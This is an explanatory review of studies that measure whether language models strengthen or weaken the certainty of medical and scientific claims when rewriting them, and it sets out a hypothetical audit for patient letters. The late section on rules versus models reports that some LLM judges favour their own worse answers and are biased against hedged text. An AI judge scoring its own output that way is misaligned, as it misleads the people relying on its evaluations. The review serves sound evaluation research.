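Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better. The researchers tested them on the task with the most changes in each field. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that each model inflated or deflated:

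| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | X-ray paraphrase: inflated | X-ray paraphrase: deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
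| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

On news, the share of findings strengthened or weakened fell from 75 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 changed slightly more findings than GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 weakened 31 per cent of findings in its news versions and strengthened 15 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened more X-ray sentences than it strengthened. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model and the task, so an auditor has to measure it for each model. Stronger models have since succeeded these, and their rates could differ.

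GPT-5.4 mini, which was also the judge, had the lowest overall rate in both tasks. A judge might favour its own style, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the retrained classifier also gave GPT-5.4 mini a lower rate than GPT-5.4 nano on both tasks.

#### Asking models to preserve certainty

The researchers also added instructions to the two science prompts, one at a time. With all of them in place, including "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text", the average rate of change fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news.

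The instruction about certainty reduced the imbalance more than it reduced the number of errors. For paraphrases, the ratio of inflation to deflation fell from 1.4 to 1.0. An audit that reported only the average change across all the rewrites might show almost no change, even though the judge's ratings differed for two out of five.

Changes in certainty became more common when the models always chose the most probable next word, and most of the additional changes inflated certainty.

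### From sentences to whole documents

A document is harder to judge because a rewrite can merge, reorder or drop its claims. Belem and colleagues added a step in which the judge matches claims across the two texts before comparing their certainty. For X-ray reports, it matches sentences instead. The judge marks anything without a counterpart as not applicable, so omissions do not count as changes in certainty.

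In 500 abstracts of academic papers, the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of matched claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of matched sentences, and the ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 0.9 for Llama to 4.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most of the drop in radiology probably comes from the mix of sentences. In the single-sentence test, half the sources were uncertain. The full reports had to contain at least one uncertain sentence, but most of their other sentences describe what is visible. The reports behind the single-sentence test averaged about six sentences. If one in six is hedged and a model strengthens 25 to 30 per cent of those, inflation affects 4 to 5 per cent of all sentences. The published inflation rates are lower, at 1.4 to 3.3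 per cent, so the mix may not explain the whole drop.

The rest could come from the models or from the judge. A model given the whole report has more context, and a judge that must match many sentences may miss small changes. The researchers refined the radiology version on 160 pairs with known changes, but they did not test it on separate pairs or against independent human labels. They had no pairs with known changes for the abstracts.

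### Why the judge and the cue list give such different rates

Du and colleagues reported that models turned 38 to 45 per cent of the conditions they kept into flat assertions under plain prompts. For X-ray reports, Belem and colleagues reported changes in 12.5 to 38 per cent of single sentences and 2 to 5 per cent of sentences in whole reports. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so different models cannot be the main reason. The studies also differ in what they counted:

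| | Du and colleagues | Belem and colleagues, radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports | Findings sections of chest X-ray reports |
| Unit | A condition with its cue | A sentence |
| Firm positive statements | Left out | Included |
| Negations | 35% of pairs, and a lost "no" can count as an assertion | Treated as firm statements |
| Divided by | Conditions found in the rewrite | All sentences, or matched sentences in whole reports |
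| Instrument | Rules and a cue list | Language-model judge |

The choice of denominator alone can nearly halve a rate. In its plain-prompt summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned 42 per cent of the conditions it kept into flat assertions, or 23 per cent of all the source conditions. For patient versions, the corresponding figure is 15 per cent.

Those figures look close to the judge's inflation rates for the same model, 20 per cent for X-ray paraphrases and about 12 per cent for patient versions, but the match is largely accidental. The lower figures from Du and colleagues reflect conditions that disappeared from the rewrite or that the program could not find, while those from Belem and colleagues reflect sentences that had no hedge to lose.

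A fairer comparison uses only hedged sources. For the least certain quarter of X-ray sentences, the judge found inflation in 25 to 30 per cent of rewrites. In the whole-report results, Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated 2.8 per cent of matched sentences. If one in six of those sentences was hedged and all the inflation occurred in hedged sentences, the rate for hedged sentences was lower, at about 17 per cent.

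So the remaining gap is between roughly 17–30 per cent and the cue-list study's 38–45 per cent. Part of it may be real, since summarising a long hospital record is more likely to remove hedges than paraphrasing one sentence. But the cue list could also account for the gap. By the formula for missed paraphrases, a true loss rate of 27.5 per cent would appear as 42 per cent if the program missed one in five surviving cues.

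Belem and colleagues provide one direct test of how much the instrument matters, because they also scored the same rewrites with the retrained classifier. For X-ray paraphrases, the classifier found changes in 6 to 13 per cent of sentences and the judge in 24 to 38 per cent. The judge's rate was two to four times as high for the same models, sentences and denominator. The classifier counts a change only when a sentence moves between its three categories, so it would not count many of the differences the judge called "slight".

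The judge and the classifier can also give different results on whether rewrites mostly inflate or deflate certainty. According to the judge's labels, Llama deflated X-ray sentences more often than it inflated them, but the classifier detected about six times as much inflation as deflation in the same rewrites. Whether Llama is an exception in radiology therefore depends on the instrument, whereas GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science under both.

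Neither rewriting study ran a cue list and a judge on the same rewrites, so the size of the cue list's error remains an estimate. The judge is probably better for comparing a rewrite with its source, because it can recognise a reworded hedge and an added booster, and its answers track readers' judgments at least for scientific findings. For radiology, this is an inference from the judge's performance elsewhere until readers rate the same X-ray sentences that the judge rates.

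## What should the expressed certainty be compared with?

The cue lists and judges described so far compare a rewrite with its source. When a model answers a doctor's question, there may be no single source, and even a faithful rewrite can repeat an exaggeration from its source. An auditor can instead compare the expressed certainty with a formal grade of the evidence, how often similar claims prove right, or the model's internal confidence. Whether a sentence passes can depend on which of these the auditor chooses.

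### One claim, four yardsticks

Suppose a doctor asks about an invented medicine, drug A, and a model writes, "Drug A probably prevents second heart attacks." In a survey quoted in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, the median reader took "probably" to mean 0.70. The auditor then gathers these facts, also invented:

| Yardstick | What the auditor finds | Verdict on "probably" | Question it answers |
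|---|---|---|---|
| Source (abstract) | "Drug A prevents second heart attacks." | Too weak | Did the model keep the authors' level of certainty? |
| Source (discussion section) | "Drug A may prevent second heart attacks." | Too strong | The same |
| Evidence grade | Moderate | About right | Did the evidence at the time justify the wording? |
| Correctness | A later, larger trial finds no benefit | None from one claim | How often are claims worded like this right? |
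| Internal confidence | 19 of 20 repeated answers agree (0.95) | Too weak | Did the wording match how sure the model was? |

These verdicts are compatible because they address different questions. The correctness row has no verdict, even though the claim turned out to be false, because one false claim doesn't show that "probably" was the wrong word. If 70 of every 100 claims that the model calls probable are true, "probably" is the right word for all 100, including the 30 false ones, such as the claim about drug A.

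### The wording of the source

Expressed certainty is easiest to compare with the source text. The auditor can check each claim as soon as the model has written it, without a later diagnosis or access to the model. This comparison also fits the purpose of a summary, which is to pass on the radiologist's opinion without revising it.

The main weakness of using a source as the standard is that the source may itself overclaim. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) found that a research paper may also state the same result more strongly in some places than in others. Thelwall asked whether abstracts sound more certain than the rest of the paper, because paywalls and copyright can leave a language model with only the abstract.

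Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the full text of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The model identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it, with separate ratings for the abstract, discussion and conclusions. Of 34,073 articles, 14,149 received all three ratings. Many of the others lacked a separate discussion or conclusion.

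The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals, which cover agronomy, chemistry, electronics, healthcare, mathematics and sustainability. The abstract had the highest rating in some of these, including the healthcare journal, and the conclusions had the highest in others. The three sections had similar ratings in the humanities and social science journals.

Abstracts expressed more certainty than discussions, where authors usually set out limitations and other explanations. Conclusions were often as strong as abstracts or stronger, so the result doesn't show that abstracts overstate papers as a whole. Because one model gave all three ratings in a single reply, the ratings may partly reflect a general expectation that discussions are cautious.

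No person checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that this was unnecessary because the question was how a language model would interpret the paper. That argument is reasonable for predicting what a model might absorb from abstracts, but an auditor measuring expressed certainty needs to know how readers would interpret each section. Thelwall also did not have a model write summaries from abstracts alone, so the overconfidence that the paper's title refers to remains a prediction.

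An auditor who compares a summary with a paper must therefore state which section is the source. A summary that copies the abstract's certainty has a δ of zero against the abstract but may have a positive δ against the discussion. When the full text is available, the discussion is the safer choice for medical claims, because a summary that omits its caveats can mislead a doctor even if the abstract omits them too.

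### A grade for the evidence

Medical organisations have formal systems for judging evidence strength.

In the most widely used system, GRADE, reviewers look at all the studies of a treatment's effect and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, include too few patients, or test different patients or treatments from the ones in question. They also lower it if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it, for instance, when the effect is very large.

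If several sound trials of drug A recorded too few heart attacks in total to give a precise answer, reviewers might lower their rating of the evidence one step, from high to moderate. Reviewers often write "probably" for moderate evidence and "may" for low, so an auditor can use GRADE to check whether the wording matches the grade.

Other systems measure something slightly different. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that assesses screening and other preventive care, gives each service a grade of A, B, C or D, or an I for insufficient evidence. The grades A to D reflect both how certain the panel is and how much the service helps. A D means the panel is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, so an auditor would be wrong to read it as a sign of weak evidence.

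Evidence grades have the advantage of assessing a claim against what people could have known when the model wrote it. They can expose an overclaim that the model copied faithfully from its source, and they don't penalise the model if a later trial contradicts the claim. One catalogue lists 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them, so such reversals are common enough to matter.

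The main weakness is that GRADE rates general claims about treatments and has no grade for a claim about one patient, such as "this patient has pneumonia". For individual cases, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a substitute, a score from 1 to 5 assigned by a reviewer. An answer gets a 1 if it expresses false certainty about an ambiguous case, and a 4 if its confidence is proportionate to the evidence and it separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing. This still requires a reviewer with the expertise to judge the evidence in every case.

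#### Asking a model for the grade

Formal grading is slow, so an auditor might want a language model to do it. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether models can (*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, 2026), using 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had some rating of their evidence, which Tayebi Arasteh converted to four levels from high to very low.

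The study covered 22 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and obtained grades from each in two ways. The first was to show the model a claim and ask it to choose one of the four levels. The second was to train a simple classifier to predict the grade from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally after reading the last word of the claim. Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on 14,425 claims and tested it on 3,093.

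The table gives the median results across models. Several models gave no usable grade when asked, so the first row covers 16 models and the second covers 15. The last row is a baseline calculated from the published label counts.

| Method | Correct grade | Rank correlation with the true grade |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated grade, no examples | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Model's stated grade, eight examples | 21.8% | 0.08 |
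| Classifier reading the hidden state | 47.1% | 0.34 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | None |

Tayebi Arasteh compares the accuracy figures with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. But nearly half the test claims are graded "low", so always answering "low" would be slightly more accurate than the classifier. The correlations are more informative, and show that the hidden states carry some information about the grade while the stated grades carry almost none. The classifier's median AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen claim with a given grade above one without that grade, was also better than guessing, at 71.8 per cent against 50.

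Most of that information seems to come from the vocabulary of the claims. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences, without a language model, had an AUROC of 78.9 per cent, and adding the hidden states made it worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the hidden-state classifier on claims from two of the grading systems and tested it on the third, its AUROC fell to 52.0 per cent, close to guessing. It had apparently learned only which words go with which source or topic, which doesn't help with a new kind of claim.

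A classifier that predicted the evidence grade from the density of hedges, the length of the claim and how common its words were scored about 11 points below the hidden-state classifier. An auditor would therefore learn little about how good the evidence was by counting hedges in these claims.

The grades are also open to question. About 96 per cent of the graded claims describe single trials from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database. Tayebi Arasteh graded these claims by ranking the trials on a computed risk-of-bias score. Judging by the counts, roughly the best quarter were graded "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low". Nobody could tell from a one-sentence finding which band its trial fell into, so the models' failure to identify the band is weak evidence about whether they could grade a full set of trial reports.

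The conversion to four levels is inconsistent too. A claim counts as "high" if the Community Preventive Services Task Force, which evaluates public health measures, finds strong evidence against a measure. A D grade from the US Preventive Services Task Force counts as "very low", although it also reflects a confident finding that a service does not help. This affects few claims, because that panel supplied only 122 of them.

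An auditor therefore should not trust the grade that a model like these gives when shown only a claim. The study doesn't show whether a stronger model could grade evidence usefully if given the trial reports, because it included no models available only through a company's service and supplied no reports.

### How often such claims prove right

Patients ultimately care about correctness, and a source's overclaiming cannot distort it. If a model's "probably" claims turn out to be true 40 per cent of the time, the model is overclaiming, whatever wording its sources used.

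The difficulty is the number of claims it takes. To check that "probably" claims are right 70 per cent of the time, to within 5 points either way, an auditor needs about

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

claims containing that word, each with a known outcome. Rarer phrases would take much longer to collect.

Hospital outcomes are also incomplete, which can bias the result. A patient whose pneumonia seems likely may get a CT scan that confirms it or rules it out, while one who seems well goes home without one. The claims with known outcomes are then mostly those that somebody already had reason to check.

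Examination questions avoid this problem because their answers are known, but they leave out cases in which the information supports no firm answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that most medical question-answering benchmarks assume the correct answer is always among the options. Real patients often have incomplete histories and ambiguous signs. A model could therefore be well calibrated on such a benchmark without being tested on the cases in which a hedge matters most.

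A model can score well on calibration even when its hedging is useless. Suppose it says "probably" before every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its wording doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. An auditor also has to check whether the firmer claims are right more often than the tentative ones.

Terranova and colleagues tested several ways of measuring a model's confidence by comparing the confidence with whether the answers were correct. They gave 23 model variants, with up to 32 billion parameters, 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They grouped the answers by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero.

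The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters had the lowest error. Agreement across ten repeated answers came next, followed by verbal hedges. The percentages the models stated had the highest error.

The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options and tested five of the models on open questions. Hedges then did a little better, with an error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the average probability of the words in the answer. But an error of 0.49 means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 49 percentage points on average. An auditor should not assume that multiple-choice results apply to free text such as a patient letter.

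### The model's internal confidence

Comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence can reveal when the model states a claim without hedging but gives conflicting answers when asked repeatedly. The auditor needs neither a source nor a known outcome, and can therefore make this comparison for almost any claim, as long as they can ask the model about it again.

Its main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Drug A did not work, yet 19 of 20 answers said that it did. A model trained many times on the same overconfident abstract might well behave like this, and the comparison would then favour stronger wording for a false claim.

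#### Does each hedge have its own level of confidence?

If a model always used "likely" when its internal confidence was about 0.8 and "possibly" when it was about 0.4, an auditor could use a table to convert its phrases into confidence levels. The table would not have to match human usage, as long as the model used the phrases consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this idea with 13 models and 11 datasets covering general knowledge, science, reasoning and the detection of false answers.

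The researchers told each model to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. For every sentence *s* in an answer, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question. A second model judged whether each new answer was consistent with the sentence. A consistent answer scored 0, a contradictory one scored 1, and one that did not settle the matter scored 0.5. The internal confidence in the sentence is

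conf(*s*) = 1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) ÷ 20,

where the *x* values are those scores. If 14 answers are consistent, 4 contradict the sentence and 2 don't settle it, the confidence is 1 − (4 + 1) ÷ 20, or 0.75.

The *marker internal confidence* of a hedge is the average of these values over all the sentences in which the hedge appears:

MIC(*E*, *M*, *D*) = [conf(*s*₁) + … + conf(*s*ₛ)] ÷ *S*.

Here *E* is the hedge, *M* the model, *D* the dataset, and *S* the number of sentences containing the hedge. The researchers kept only hedges that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

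They then used the averages from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across the 13 models when the new questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one.

Errors of that size are serious because the hedges' values lie close together. For GPT-5, their standard deviation within a dataset was on average 16 per cent of their mean. The mean cannot exceed 1, so the standard deviation was typically at most 0.16, while the average error on a new dataset was 0.26. Moving to a different kind of question therefore changed the meaning of a hedge by more than hedges usually differed from one another.

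The values for Qwen3-32B show what this looks like:

| Hedge | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | School science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was much higher for its "possibly" answers in science than for its "probably" answers to hard factual questions. An auditor who used a single table of hedge words for both tasks would wrongly rank the "probably" answers as more confident.

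Question difficulty explains part of this. On easy questions, a model's repeated answers mostly agree, so every hedge accompanies high confidence. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset was above 0.6.

The order of the hedges, like their values, can change between datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences. The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the apparent stability came from unhedged sentences, which kept a steady place in the ranking while the hedges changed places.

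These results are evidence against using any fixed table to convert a cue into a model's confidence. An auditor can still use the radiologists' ratings and the ranking of 42 phrases described earlier to estimate how a reader would interpret a phrase, but not to recover the model's confidence when it generated the phrase. An auditor could build a separate table for each model and task, but this would require sampling repeated answers, and it is simpler and more accurate to use those samples to measure confidence in each claim directly.

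The study is a limited guide to medical text because the models wrote short answers under instructions to hedge, and none of the datasets consists of patient records. A model that regularly summarises similar reports might hedge more consistently, since errors were lower within a single dataset.

#### Support and dissent

Terranova and colleagues similarly found that the ranges people assigned to hedges did not match the models' internal confidence in the corresponding answers.

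Their results for readers are more encouraging. Seven to ten native speakers of each language read answers such as "I guess d" and marked the lowest and highest chance that the AI seemed to give its answer. The researchers then built a program that estimates the rating of a new phrase from the ratings of the most similar phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates of the average rating were off by 0.075 on average. Estimating how certain an answer sounds to readers therefore seems feasible, even though inferring internal confidence from the wording does not.

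The method's error would probably be larger on natural text. A language model had been asked to write the phrases at four distinct levels of confidence, whereas natural hedges would lie closer together. The researchers also excluded raters who gave very low values to phrases meant as confident or very high values to phrases meant as doubtful. Individual readers gave wide ranges, with an average gap of 23 percentage points between their lowest and highest values in English and 29 in Hindi.

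The mapping would need separate values for each language, so an auditor of translated patient letters could not simply translate an English table. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident phrases higher than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident phrases lower.

Terranova and colleagues also found that asking for a hedge can change the internal measure. The calibration error of the answer-letter probabilities averaged 0.11 when models gave only a letter, and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and included worked examples. Internal confidence measured with one prompt may therefore poorly match text generated with a different prompt, so an auditor should sample the repeated answers using the prompt that produced the text.

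The strongest evidence that a model can keep to a fixed table comes from Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, who gave models samples of predicted probabilities and asked for a verbal description. Most of the nine models did badly, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing words that followed the order of the probabilities. Its use of those words was also within 0.08, on average, of their published reference values. So at least one model has a stable vocabulary for a probability that it can work out from numbers it is given. The experiment did not test whether the model would use that vocabulary as reliably for its own confidence.

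The same experiment shows why repeated sampling cannot replace a check on correctness. The models also had to describe how uncertain each prediction was. GPT-5.4 always described the same numbers the same way, as it had for the probabilities, but this time it scored only 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. An auditor who checked only whether its answers agreed with each other would have rated both sets of descriptions as equally reliable.

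## How would an audit be put together from these parts?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn radiology reports into letters for patients and wants to know whether the letters sound more certain than the reports. The team has chosen the reports' wording as the standard for comparison. The procedure below is a synthesis. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, but no published study seems to have tested the whole procedure.

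| Step | Clinical resource that helps | What the team has to replace or add |
|---|---|---|
| Split the letter into claims | i2b2's unit of one condition; BioScope's scopes | A filter for advice |
| Match each claim to the report | Medical thesaurus | Everyday names for conditions |
| Record omissions | None | A separate count |
| Run a cue detector | Clinical cue lists, for the report | A list for letters, with conversational hedges and boosters |
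| Compare the two wordings | Radiologists' ratings of phrases, as a rough check | A pairwise judge |
| Label a sample by hand | i2b2's definition of "possible" | Guidelines for firmer, unchanged and weaker |
| Correct and report the rates | None | Error rates measured on the team's own letters |

### Splitting the letter and matching it to the report

Language models split text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 long answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer and 13 that made sense only with the surrounding text. But they had no separate criterion for whether a claim kept its hedge, which matters most in a confidence audit.

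It is safer to have the model copy each claim than paraphrase it. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to reproduce each claim verbatim, so that later steps check the original wording. The method uses compressed models that run on consumer hardware, so a hospital could do this step without sending letters to another company.

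The team can then check the split with a program. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) requires every name, date and number in a sentence to appear in at least one of the claims made from it. Adding hedges to that list would catch any hedge the split dropped.

Two of their other rules would need changing. One splits off adverbial clauses, which could turn "return to hospital if you develop a fever" into the separate claim "you develop a fever". Another removes near-duplicates, and might delete either "pneumonia is possible" or "pneumonia is present" if it counts them as near-duplicates.

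A language model can propose matches that a medical thesaurus would probably miss, such as "a partly collapsed area" with "atelectasis", and a person should check a sample of them.

The team also has to decide in advance which documents count as the source, because the choice can change the results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web searches lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for methods that write long answers. It also changed how the methods ranked. In the hospital's case, "you have pneumonia" may overstate the X-ray report but accurately reflect a later laboratory result.

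The running example would produce these entries:

| Claim | Report | Letter | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Stated as fact | Missing | Omitted |
| Atelectasis | "may represent" | "You have a partly collapsed area" | Inflated |
| Pneumonia | "cannot be excluded" | "have not ruled out" | Unchanged |

The letter omits one of the report's three claims and inflates one of the two it keeps. The omission rate is one in three and the inflation rate is one in two, so the team should not add them, because their denominators differ. The team should also count claims that appear only in the letter separately, and count a claim once even if the letter repeats it.

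### Detecting hedges and comparing the wording

The cue detector runs on the report with a clinical list and on the letter with a broader one. It flags conditions that are hedged in the report but not in the letter. A pairwise judge then compares the matched claims in both orders and labels the letter's version as firmer, unchanged or weaker. A person reviews the cases where the detector and the judge disagree.

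The judge should be asked only about certainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure", more so than against answers containing expressions of confidence. A judge asked which version is better might therefore choose the letter that had lost its hedge.

The team should also test the judge on pairs that should be ties. Jeong and colleagues have released 120 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which a language model changed the reporting style while trying to keep the clinical meaning. In the full set of 480 pairs, radiologists found only six with a difference that could change a clinical decision. But two reports can lead to the same treatment without sounding equally certain, and only about ten of the released pairs reword the hedges, so the team would need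 to add pairs from its own letters.

### Rules or language models?

Anyone can inspect a rule, find out why it failed and run it again next year with the same result. Rules also avoid using a language model to judge language-model output. However, they recognise far fewer paraphrases than language models do. Du and colleagues accepted that their rules would miss some hedges in exchange for more reliable labels, which suits a benchmark, but in an audit of rewrites a missed hedge looks like inflated confidence.

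A judge might favour its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. It compares how often the judge preferred its own answer with how often it preferred an equally poor answer from another model, put in place of its own. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference, because a judge will sometimes choose a bad answer when a question is hard for it, whoever wrote the answer.

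On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6 per cent of the self-preference measured by the methods of earlier studies. Some judges were still biased after the correction. Gemma 2 9B preferred its own worse answer 43.5 per cent of the time on one set of instructions, and 22.9 points of that remained. On a reading test, the correction took a Qwen2.5 model from 30.0 per cent to −6.5, which means it preferred its own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers.

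Those judges are older models that compared the quality of answers, not their certainty, but the same design would work in an audit. The team can take letters that people agree are inflated and compare how often the judge misses the inflation in its own letters and in another model's. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace this test.

There is also a middle way, in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a simpler program combines the answers. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, used it to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The model gave each question a score from 1 to 10, and a small neural network trained on English examples turned the scores into a verdict. With the largest Qwen3 model as the judge, average accuracy over four other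 languages was 81.6 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent when the same model gave a verdict directly. (These figures give faithful and unfaithful texts equal weight.)

An audit could check whether the letter still hedges the condition, whether the hedge is weaker, and whose doubt it expresses. The results would show why the judge reached its verdict, although nobody seems to have tested this approach on certainty.

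The language model is better for comparing a letter with its report, because letters to patients are mostly paraphrase. Rules are more useful for checking the split, confirming that a quoted hedge is in the letter, and providing a measure that stays the same when a company updates its model. Neither method can be used to measure its own error rate.

### How many claims to label by hand

The missed-paraphrase formula needs *r*, the share of surviving hedges that the detector recognises. If *r* is near 0.8 and the team wants to know it to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about

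1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

hand-labelled claims that still have a hedge in the letter. Finding them means reading more than 246 claims. If the true inflation rate is 27.5 per cent, 72.5 per cent of the hedged conditions that the letters keep will still have a hedge, so the team must read about 246 ÷ 0.725, or 339.

The formula assumes the claims are independent. Ten hedges from one letter may all use the same phrase, so taking one claim from each of many letters is better.

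The margin on *r* carries over into the corrected rate. With an apparent inflation rate of 42 per cent, the true rate is 1 − 0.58 ÷ *r*, which is 22.7 per cent if *r* is 0.75, 27.5 per cent if it is 0.80 and 31.8 per cent if it is 0.85. The table also allows for sampling error in the apparent rate, assuming that the detector has checked 5,000 conditions and never labels a flat assertion as hedged.

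| Surviving hedges labelled | Margin on *r* | 95% interval for true inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 20–35% |
| 246 | ±5 points | 23–32% |
| 984 | ±2.5 points | 25–30% |

Real detectors do sometimes mistake flat assertions for hedged ones, so the team also needs *s*, the share of flat assertions that the detector labels correctly. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labelling between the two kinds of claim. In the notation used here, with *a* as the apparent rate, it is

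surviving hedges ÷ flat assertions = (1 ÷ *a* − 1) × √[(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *s*)].

If *a* is 0.42, *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.95, or 246 surviving hedges to 126 flat assertions. The corrected rate of 31 per cent then has an interval of about 26 to 37 per cent. Because *r* and *s* are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten claims of each kind to get rough values.

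On these numbers, the detector may not be worth using. Reading 339 randomly chosen conditions already gives the team a direct estimate of the inflation rate, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.275 × 0.725 ÷ 339), or about 4.8 points. The corrected detector has the same margin after checking 5,000 conditions.

Lee and colleagues work out when machine labels give a more precise answer than the same number of human labels used alone. By their formula, a detector that is equally accurate on both kinds of claim must be right at least 85 per cent of the time. They tested seven language-model judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini did reach the required accuracy on an easier benchmark.

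A detector with a recall of 0.8 is still useful if the team can reuse its error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as the detector's accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same. The team could therefore label one set of letters and apply the error rates to next month's letters, but a new model, prompt or type of report would require new labels.

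The labelling also needs a rule for disagreements. Jeong and colleagues had two radiologists judge each pair of reports, adding a third if the two disagreed and a fourth if all three gave different answers. The radiologists were unanimous on clinical equivalence for 68.5 per cent of the pairs. Agreement should be lower in an audit of certainty, because small differences in certainty are hard to judge.

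### Reporting inflation and deflation separately

A judge with three possible verdicts needs a correction for each direction. Belem and colleagues' judge, for example, recognised 91 per cent of strengthened scientific findings but also called 9 per cent of the equal pairs inflated. For weakened findings, the figures were 99 and 4 per cent. If *I*, *D* and *U* are the true shares of inflated, deflated and unchanged claims, then

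reported inflation = 0.91*I* + 0.09*U*

reported deflation = 0.99*D* + 0.04*U*

*I* + *D* + *U* = 1.

Suppose the judge marks 25 per cent of the claims in the hospital's letters as inflated and 10 per cent as deflated. Solving the equations gives corrected rates of about 20 per cent and 7 per cent. Reporting only the difference, 13 points, would hide that more than a quarter of the claims had changed. If the letters had changed nothing, this judge would still have marked 9 per cent of claims as inflated. The hospital would need error rates from its own labelled letters, because the ones used here come from only 100 scientific pairs of each kind.

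The final report should give inflated, deflated and unchanged claims as shares of the claims kept in the letters, with an interval for each share and a line for cases that nobody could settle. It should also give omissions as a share of the source's claims, since otherwise a model could lower its inflation rate by leaving out every uncertain diagnosis.

### When hedging becomes a training target

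A team that can measure hedging may want to use that measure to train a model. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes chest X-ray reports and learned to hedge during training. When its reasoning expresses doubt about part of an image, the system is supposed to look at that part again.

The researchers first trained it to find the regions that radiologists had described with hedges. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,900 worked examples of reasoning. In the examples that included a second look, a language model had rewritten the relevant sentences to contain a hedge from a fixed list of twelve, including "may", "likely" and "appears". If a rewritten sentence failed an automatic check twice, a program inserted "may".

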